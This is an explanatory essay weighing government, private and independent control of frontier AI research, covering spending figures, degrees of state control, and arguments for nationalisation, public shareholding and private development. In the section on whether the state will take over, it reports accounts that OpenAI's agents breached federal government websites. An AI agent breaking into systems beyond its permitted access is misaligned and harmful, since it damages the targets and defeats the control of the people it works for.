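# Government, private or independent control of frontier AI research

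## Who builds frontier AI, and the degrees of government control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the research that produces them. Private companies do almost all of this research. The best known are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Some people think a government should take over the research because they consider it too dangerous or too powerful to leave to companies. Others want companies to keep it. A third group would give it to independent teams, where no government agency or company selling AI products decides the team's research agenda, its staffing or what it publishes.

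The leading companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though authors define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Whoever built either one first might gain a great deal of economic and military power, so who runs a few laboratories has become a political question.

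### What the research consists of

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on numbers called model weights. During training, the developer feeds enormous quantities of text and other data through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Pre-training, the long first stage, gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, write working code and refuse certain requests. Both stages use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems.

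Most of the money that AI developers spend on research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as smaller experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems generate. Developers also train models that they never release. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and final runs made up an estimated 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. Three companies is a small sample and the error bars are wide, but final runs were the smaller part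 of the spending at all three.

Testers, some of them from outside the company, check whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it behaves as its developer intended. Security staff try to stop spies, criminals and disloyal employees from stealing the results of training.

Model weights are the obvious target for theft, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department created an export licensing category for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

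Training methods may matter as much as model weights. Barnett and Scher list the security of "algorithmic secrets" beside that of weights. If most of the research budget goes on finding out what works, as the spending figures suggest, a rival who learns the methods can avoid much of that expense. It is less certain that rivals save money this way in practice. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, spent a larger share of its compute on final runs, as would be expected if it had saved on research. But Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

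A newer concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems design experiments, write training code and improve the next model. A developer that gets this to work could speed up its own progress well before it releases anything, and regulators and competitors might not notice. The remaining sensitive items are abilities of the finished model, above all breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological or chemical weapons.

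The access a government needs depends on what it wants to control. Its testers can check a model for hacking ability from outside the laboratory if they have a copy of the model or a connection to it. To protect the weights or know how far automated research has gone, the government needs somebody inside the laboratory or a company that reports honestly.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

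Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, recorded 95 notable AI models in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and other bodies produced two. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together released 42. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and citations, so the list is incomplete, and many of the models on it are some way behind the frontier. But companies lead by so much that a different selection is unlikely to reverse the result.

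No government is known to run a frontier AI laboratory, but governments own or share many AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or public-private ones in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. Private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI capacity.

Funding is just as lopsided. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly fifty times the roughly $5.9 billion in federal AI grants and contracts in 2024. Federal AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 totaled about $20.4 billion.

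Even that comparison overstates public spending on frontier research, because little of the federal money appears to fund it. About 86% of the 2024 total was grants, mostly from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, and the median grant over the twelve years was $304,000. Stanford HAI puts the rest at $810 million, about three-quarters of it from the Defense Department. These figures come from a federal procurement database that would not show classified contracts, so actual defence spending may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall comparison.

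Even larger sums go into data centres. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments over the year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon's share was about $220 billion, Google's $195–205 billion, Microsoft's about $170 billion and Meta's $135–145 billion. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The total is roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, and most of it is going to AI, according to a New York Times count cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

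These sums cover more than frontier research. Data centres also run ordinary cloud services and older AI products, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Adding the capital spending to the private investment would also count some money twice, because developers spend much of what investors give them on renting compute from the cloud companies. OpenAI's compute budget is a better guide to the cost of running a single frontier developer. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Part of that goes on serving customers.

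The US government's main body for testing such models is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in 2026). It received $10 million in the last appropriation, which the four big companies spend about every seven minutes at their planned rate for 2026. The money came out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members of Congress cite both appropriations in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks for full funding in the following year. Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional statement as "up to" $10 million for CAISI, while Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Public money for outside researchers is on a similar scale. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts $30 million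 in new appropriations for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics and students access to computing power.

CAISI tests models rather than building them, so its budget need not match a developer's. The US government spends trillions of dollars a year and could pay for a frontier laboratory, but it would be starting almost from nothing. The companies have the experienced staff, the working methods and most of the chips, so a government that wanted to do the research itself would have to hire, buy or seize what it needed.

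Public and private money are less clearly separated in China. Government guidance funds there put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures probably understate total AI investment in China.

### The scale of government control

Nationalisation strictly means a government taking ownership of a company or an industry. Some writers use the word much more loosely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies, export controls, security vetoes and companies' dependence on government purchases, and that by this definition the nationalisation of AI is already under way. Governments do tend to gain control in small steps, but this definition is too wide to be much use, since it covers both a company that needs an export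 licence and one that the state has seized. "Soft nationalisation" is a better term for the middle ground, where a government gains a large say over companies through contracts, law, shares or pressure without taking them over.

Seven degrees of control, from the lightest to the heaviest, differ as follows.

| Degree of control | Who owns the work | Who directs it | Who sees the results | Who can stop it |
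|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The company | The company, within the law | The company; regulators see what the law obliges it to report | The company; regulators or courts if it breaks the law |
| Purchasing | The company, except for anything the contract hands over | The company; the agency sets requirements for what it buys | The company; the agency sees what it pays for | The company; the agency can only end its own contract |
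| Pre-release testing | The company | The company | The company and the government's testers | The company; the government too, if release needs its approval |
| Shareholding | The company, with the government as part-owner | The managers; the government has a say if its shares carry votes | The company; the government sees more if it has a board seat | The company; the government if it has a majority or a veto |
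| Legal compulsion | The company | The government, for whatever the order covers | The company and the government | The government, within the limits of the law; courts can block the order |
| Forced merger of companies | One merged company, private or partly public | The merged company's managers, on the government's terms | The merged company and the government | The government, and the managers if the terms allow it |
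| Government-run laboratory | The government | An agency, or a contractor following the agency's programme | Officials and staff with clearance, unless the agency publishes | The agency's political masters; the legislature by cutting funds |

The table's order is approximate. A small block of non-voting shares gives a government less influence than a testing law that lets it forbid a release, even though shareholding is further down the table. The testing row also covers two different arrangements. Under voluntary testing, the company decides how to respond to the testers' findings. If release requires approval, the government can block the release, but not the research behind the model or the company's internal use of it.

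Government purchasing is the mildest form of control beyond regulation when a company has many other customers. It becomes a stronger form of control when one agency accounts for a large part of the company's revenue, or when a government buyer insists on uses the company has ruled out, which is the issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Legal compulsion leaves a company's ownership unchanged but takes away some of the owner's choices. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, gave the president the power to make companies fill government orders ahead of their other business. A similar order to an AI developer might require it to supply a model, reserve compute or tighten its security. In a forced merger, the government would go further and make competing developers pool their staff, chips and weights. How that could work in practice remains largely unexplored. Barnett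 and Scher list as an open research question how a national project might bring in other developers, at home or abroad.

Staff at a government laboratory may work for a contractor instead of the civil service. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns or funds the site and an outside body, such as a university, runs it. Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, has worked this way since the 1940s. Tighter government control also makes research more likely to be classified, which means that access is legally restricted to people who hold a government clearance and need to know the information.

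### Ownership, command and number

Arguments about government control often combine three separate questions: who owns the developer, who commands it, and how many developers there are. Kalash, for example, wants any public stake in an AI company to sit in a separate fund, with capped or suspended votes and no power over the models' outputs, which would give the government ownership but almost no command. A compulsory order lets a government command a developer it doesn't own.

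The number of developers is a separate question from who controls them. A centralised project is a single national or allied programme that does all frontier AI development. It could in principle be private, if a government licensed one company and closed the others. Public ownership also does not imply a single laboratory. The US government owns both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which have competed over the design of nuclear weapons for decades.

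Barnett and Scher's scenarios show what happens when the three travel together. In their "US National Project" the government races to develop advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch" private companies carry on with little interference. The authors credit the project with a central ability to impose safeguards and with limiting the spread of dangerous systems, and they count racing between companies among the faults of the light-touch world. (They reject both as unacceptably dangerous and favour an international halt.)

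These points have different causes. Companies race because there are several of them, and a merger would end the domestic race even if the merged firm stayed private. Safeguards depend on command, and the government could impose many of the same ones through a binding order to five companies. It would not need to own shares in any company to get either benefit. Ownership determines who receives the profits and usually who appoints the managers, through whom the owner can also gain command. The fear of concentrated power is also mainly a fear of one project under one commander, whether that is a president or a chief executive.

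As of late 2026, US government control of frontier AI is near the light end of the scale. Private investors own the frontier developers, some states regulate them (a 2025 California law requires large developers to disclose safety protocols and incidents), and federal agencies buy their products. Pre-release testing is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. Officials have talked about taking shares in AI companies, and the government already has a stake in Intel, a chipmaker that is not a frontier developer.

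## The case for government control

Some people who want governments to run frontier AI research expect superintelligence to be a decisive weapon and think that only a state can guard and command it. Others think that elected bodies should hold power on this scale, whether or not it has a military use. Neither group wants a company's chief executive to control superintelligence, but they disagree about how much the project should resemble a military one and how many governments should share it.

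### The national security case

The best-known case for government control is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading laboratories will merge to join it.

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military value. He thinks that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The threats he lists include superhuman hackers, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could launch them. He expects civilian uses too, but thinks governments will come to see AGI as more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

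If that is right, rival states will try hard to steal the technology. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably can't protect its model weights once they are the top target of China's intelligence service. Adequate protection would mean vetting researchers severely, monitoring them constantly, making them work in sealed rooms built for secret material and limiting their freedom to leave. It would also mean defending the data centres against physical attack. He considers security almost enough on its own to justify a government project, because theft would wipe out the American lead and make American safety precautions irrelevant.

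The need for help from the intelligence agencies is an argument for close cooperation, but it doesn't by itself justify government command. A company can accept government vetting, guards and secure buildings without handing over its research programme, as defence contractors already do.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the help of the company's staff, most of whom AI would have replaced by then. Armed forces could seize power too, but constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them, while AI companies' own safeguards have a much shorter record. This comparison is weaker if AI might also replace the soldiers a coup would otherwise need. Aschenbrenner says that the companies' safeguards collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to November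 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument is mostly about time. He imagines a period when AI systems improve so fast that the situation changes every week. Safety tests give ambiguous results, someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, and then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that ordinary regulation would be far too slow, and that competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay that would shrink their lead. A single chain of command could at least make the decision. He isn't confident that a government project would make it well, but he thinks the companies would be less likely to.

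A government could also negotiate abroad in ways no company can. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests a close alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it, much as the non-proliferation treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

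Aschenbrenner allows that the project could be nationalised outright, but he expects a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government, closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian applications, as Boeing drew on its military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He notes that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because no American company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

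Technology companies are already spending so much on data centres that a very large computing cluster no longer depends on funding from Congress, which makes that part of the plan less necessary.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security consequences of trade with China, took up the idea a few months after Aschenbrenner published it. In its annual report of November 2024, it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The name refers to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the proposed measures were milder than that suggests. Congress would authorise long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the goods they needed the highest priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first. Companies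 would still do the research, and government control would consist mostly of purchasing, with some legal compulsion of suppliers.

Congress has not created a government project to build superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on a year of work and over 100 interviews with intelligence officers, AI researchers, data-centre builders and others, warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

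### Will the state take over, and should it?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim describes what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. He also calls the project "the only way", which is a recommendation. These claims need separate support, since whether a government takeover will happen and whether it should are different questions.

The prediction does partly support the recommendation, though. If a takeover is coming anyway, the government should start early, while there is time to secure the laboratories and prepare its officials, instead of stepping in during a crisis. Anyone who doubts that a takeover is coming need not accept this argument, and the recommendation then has to rest on the arguments about security, command and safety.

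One good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's argument is that the same premises would have predicted government takeovers of other technologies that stayed largely private. Electricity was powerful, spread quickly and became essential to war, since factories need it to make tanks and missiles. Yet private companies developed much of it and still run much of it. Steel, explosives and jet engines followed a similar pattern. Governments bought these technologies, often as one customer among many, and kept secret only the last few steps of turning them into weapons. Knowing how a power station works does not help a spy build a stealth bomber. Taking over an entire industry is expensive and usually adds little to security, so nuclear weapons are an unusual case, and Aschenbrenner has to show that AI is unusual in the same way.

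The hardest step in making a nuclear bomb is producing the enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants that a government can find and control. Training frontier AI models is somewhat similar because it takes huge clusters of specialised chips, and the US already treats those chips as a bottleneck in its export controls.

It's harder to say whether a trained model resembles a finished weapon. If it were more like electricity, an army would need to add its own secret tools and data before the model had much military use, and the government could leave the model in private hands and guard the additions. But if a model can do military work as soon as somebody instructs it, a thief who copies the weights gets most of the military capability.

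The comparison with electricity fitted fairly well in 2024, because models needed a lot of extra software to complete even ordinary programming tasks, but it fits less well now. In September 2026, TIME magazine asked President Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had breached federal government websites (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the reports are right, a company's own systems can attack a government without any secret military additions. However, hacking is only one military skill, and much of what an army does would still depend on equipment and information that an AI company doesn't have.

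The interview also counts against the prediction. Aschenbrenner expected a terrifying demonstration of AI, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems, to push the US government towards a takeover. The episode with the government websites was at least a mild version of this, though the websites may not be critical systems. Trump responded by threatening the companies with penalties and repeating his opposition to AI regulation. He said no when asked whether he would nationalise the frontier laboratories.

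One president's answer doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2028. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to act late. He compares the present to February 2020, when hardly anyone in authority took covid seriously, a few weeks before Congress spent trillions of dollars on it. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only about $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. But a forecast of long inaction followed by sudden change is very hard to test before its deadline, because inaction fits it too.

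The forecast is also vague about what would fulfil it. If a large defence contract with a joint venture is enough, the forecast could come true without the government running a laboratory. Predicting a merger of the leading developers would be much bolder, and there was no public sign of one by December 2026.

The government might also take over the American laboratories too late to give the United States sole control of the technology. By the time officials saw the danger, other countries and companies might have enough chips and know-how to build similar systems.

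### The democratic case

Supporters of the democratic case argue that if a technology could give its owner power over everyone else, the owner should be answerable to voters. This argument doesn't depend on a race with China.

The most extreme version of this argument is in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note about what happens if the first organisation to build AGI ends up ruling the world. If developers can reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they give it, somebody has to choose those goals and settle disputes about them, and the obvious candidate is the governing board of the project that built the system. If AI systems also quickly improve one another until they reach superintelligence, the project might get so far ahead that no one could stop it. Forethought thinks the project might then automate almost the entire economy, build an army very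 quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.

Nobody designed company boards to govern the kind of power AGI could bring. Forethought expects a private developer's AGI to obey either the chief executive or the company's formal governance. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and become a dictator. Even if the formal rules held, the largest shareholders, a tiny fraction of the population, would effectively control a world government. Forethought would rather have a government in charge because democracy is the best method tried so far for governing political power. It also expects the government to seize a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without involving other countries.

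Forethought acknowledges that, of the possible developers, a company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No higher authority can do this to a national government. Foreign countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips, but this might not work. Forethought therefore wants several democratic governments to run the project together, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. This argument only partly supports a purely American project.

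The rest of the design is meant to stop the coalition from becoming a permanent ruler itself. The member governments would agree on temporary terms and renegotiate them after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Larger countries would get more votes, partly so that the United States would be willing to join. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the weights or attack the project.

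Forethought would exclude undemocratic countries from governing the project. It doubts that the United States would ever accept a global democracy, and it thinks the loss in moral diversity would be fairly small. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is only about tenfold. That comparison depends heavily on counting in multiples. In absolute numbers, the second step adds billions more people than the first, so it isn't obvious that the loss would be small.

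Forethought's note considers a single scenario, in which AI progress is very fast, lasts a long time and stays concentrated in one organisation. Forethought argues that taking this scenario seriously makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be. It does not argue that such a project is better all things considered, and it describes its conclusions as weakly held. A reader who expects competitors to catch up within months could accept all of the reasoning and still prefer private development.

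In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?*, a later reply in The Business Times, summarises their reasons. They fear that criminals or terrorists could use advanced AI to attack power grids and banks or to design a lethal pathogen, and they point out that states control nuclear technology because of similar dangers. They also fear that a few companies' economic power will become political power. They think the public has earned a share of the profits because it paid for decades of the underlying research and produced the training data. In *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, a DBS podcast about the proposal, Baig says the public could hold a large part of the industry's equity as an alternative to full nationalisation.

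The reasons for government control support different policies. The danger of misuse is a reason to control who can use the most capable models, which a government can do by law. Fairness is a reason to share the money AI makes, and a yearly dividend could do that even if the public had no say over the research. Concern about AI companies' political power is the best argument for government ownership, though a government could instead try to break up the companies or limit their lobbying.

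The main objection to nationalisation in *Who should own AI?* is that AI is nothing like uranium. A government can inspect reactors and fence them off, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to universities, public repositories and millions of laptops. This is true of most AI, but less true of the frontier, where companies keep their best weights secret and need large, visible data centres to train them. The article partly concedes this. It accepts that the case for nationalisation is strongest for the leading models, and proposes that the state "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a catastrophe. Most of its criticism concerns nationalising chipmakers, data centres and small application companies, which a government could leave alone. Its claim that state laboratories would produce slower and less capable AI is more relevant to the frontier.

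The American journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take the companies without paying for them. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He relies heavily on statements from inside the industry, such as a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether such people are right or are helping to inflate share prices. Ackerman thinks either possibility is a reason not to leave the companies with their present owners.

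Another part of Ackerman's evidence, Anthropic's support for a draft bill, is weaker. The bill would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit any smaller disaster, but a threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue.

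Ackerman wrote the second article because readers had mistaken his proposal for a bailout. One of them pointed him to France, where the state paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He insists that the AI companies' owners should get nothing, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies over. It is doubtful that this would be legal. The act lets the government put its own orders first, which is very different from transferring ownership, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. At current valuations, a lawful purchase of the leading developers would cost trillions of dollars.

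Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests that if investors decided the two companies had no financial value, the government could take them over and return them to their original purposes. This would make nationalization cheaper, but a company that investors have abandoned is unlikely to be the one with dangerous amounts of power. The proposal doesn't cover the case in which the companies succeed.

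All of these plans would give more power to whoever is in office. Some critics on the left ask why anyone who fears President Trump would want him to control AI companies too. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, answers that he already uses regulatory power to make private companies do what he wants, including the broadcaster CBS, in which the government owns no shares. Private ownership does give companies little protection, but a president who could appoint their managers would control them more easily. Ackerman therefore still has to explain how a nationalised laboratory would resist the president in charge of it. Forethought would address the problem by dividing control between governments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an independent commission.

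### Public shareholding as a weaker form

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current course. OpenAI has since discussed a much smaller step, a minority shareholding for the government.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so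 it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. There would be seats for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on company boards. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own proposals.

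Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, enough to give every American more than $1,000. Giving $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million people would use up almost all of the $350 billion paid out each year, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises to support.

The fund would also need to raise the cash, and because companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, it might have to sell shares every year. If it sold 5% of its holding annually and received nothing else, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. After the first sale, it would no longer have guaranteed power to block decisions.

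Fortune (2026) objected that a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year is a bailout. That is a good reason not to buy shares with public money, but it applies less to Sanders's plan, which takes the shares as a tax and forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave it little chance while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but a member would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

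The stakes that the industry has discussed are far smaller. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported in June that Altman had been urging the administration to adopt a public stake for the past year, and that people had suggested figures between 1% and 5%. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) cites reports from July that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to contribute a similar amount to a public fund. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion this autumn, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per American in total rather than per year. Kalash points out that giving up a small stake may cost a company less than strict regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up.

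This has not led to any public agreement with a frontier developer. In June, Trump told reporters that a stake could make the public a partner of the AI companies and that he had already spoken to them about it, according to Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. When TIME asked in September why the government didn't take shares in the laboratories, he said, "I might." Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to Stan.

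By late November, Trump was talking about a possible stake in the chipmaker Nvidia instead, though he said he hadn't raised it with the company. By then the government owned stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the companies CBS names is a frontier AI developer.

#### What a non-voting stake would let the government decide

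Suppose the government accepted 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares. It would receive 5% of any dividends, and it could sell the shares if they rose in value. It would have no vote on the directors, who choose the chief executive, though it might get a vote on a few matters, such as changes to the rights attached to its own shares. The shares wouldn't let it stop a training run, delay a release, demand better protection for the weights or refuse a customer. Like other shareholders, the government would normally receive financial reports, but it wouldn't gain access to safety tests or research records. It would still need laws or contracts for anything to do with the models.

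Voting rights on the same 5% would help only when the other shareholders were closely divided. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, and it didn't get a seat on the board.

A much smaller holding can give the government more power if it comes with special rights. In its 2025 agreement with US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials stop the company from moving its model weights abroad or releasing a model that had failed a government test. This would work much like a licensing law, except that officials would negotiate the terms with the company, possibly without Congress.

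#### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Any valuable stake would give the government a financial interest in companies that it also regulates and buys from. If its testers found a dangerous flaw in a model a month before release, safety officials would want a delay, but the officials responsible for the shares might not, because a delay could let a competitor get ahead and reduce the value of the stake. The Defense Department, as a customer, might want the model immediately, which would be bad for safety, and at a low price, which would be bad for profits. Whenever an agency chose the company that the government partly owned, competitors would wonder whether its product was really better.

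Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that the government was supposed to be a neutral referee and now had a personal stake in the teams. The government's existing investments are also poorly organised. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. The article puts the investments' total cost at around $30 billion. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than twice that.

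Chip exports are a simpler example of the conflict. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it already takes a cut of some sales. Owning part of Nvidia would give it another financial reason to allow exports that its security officials might prefer to block. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) calls for safeguards to keep the shareholding separate from export decisions, but the government would receive the money with or without them.

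Sanders's independent commission wouldn't remove the conflict between safety and profit. Its members would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and the yearly payments to the public would depend on the companies' value. A vote to delay a profitable model might therefore reduce every American's payment. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's aims but objects that public ownership would entangle corporate profits with the public interest.

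Kalash's separate fund with capped or suspended votes would make political interference harder. However, the more passive the fund is, the less say the public has over what the companies build. A passive fund might suit people who mainly want a share of the profits, but it offers very little to Aschenbrenner, Forethought or Ackerman, because the same executives would still decide which models to train and when to release them.

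## The case for private development

Two separate arguments support leaving frontier research with companies. The market argument is that competing companies find out what works faster and more cheaply than a government agency would. The constitutional argument concerns the limits of state power. A government that owned the most capable AI could use it against its own citizens, and nobody outside the government could refuse. If a state laboratory proved as inventive as the companies, the market argument would fail, but the constitutional argument would be unaffected.

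### The market argument

Adam Thierer makes both arguments in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects both outright state ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and public shareholdings or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. In his view, any of these arrangements would oblige officials to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses are acceptable. That is plausible for the half-share that Senator Sanders wants. Officials holding a 5% stake without votes might be tempted to favour the company, but they wouldn't have to decide any of those things.

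Thierer argues on economic grounds that nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed. Many companies try different ideas, most fail, and the market rewards the rest. He notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so an official choosing a national AI champion in 2016 could not have picked it.

Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn had warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board. Kahn decided that it was beyond repair and helped to abolish it. Thierer also quotes OECD reports that found political interference and patronage in state-owned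 companies. A more recent example is US Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts similar pressures on a government data centre, such as rules requiring union staff to run it or all its equipment to be American, which would raise costs and cause delays.

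Because the airlines were private companies, their history is evidence about regulation, and it suggests that officials who control entry to an industry will protect the firms already in it. That is a good reason not to license only a few AI developers, but it is not an argument against safety rules. When the United States stopped setting air fares, it kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which still decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly.

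The internet, Thierer's favourite example, is also less clear than he suggests. He credits it to "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try things without asking officials first, and *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from the industry association NetChoice, does the same. But the Defense Department paid for the network the internet grew from, and private companies built the commercial internet afterwards. The example supports private development of a technology once the basic research exists, but it doesn't show that governments are bad at the research.

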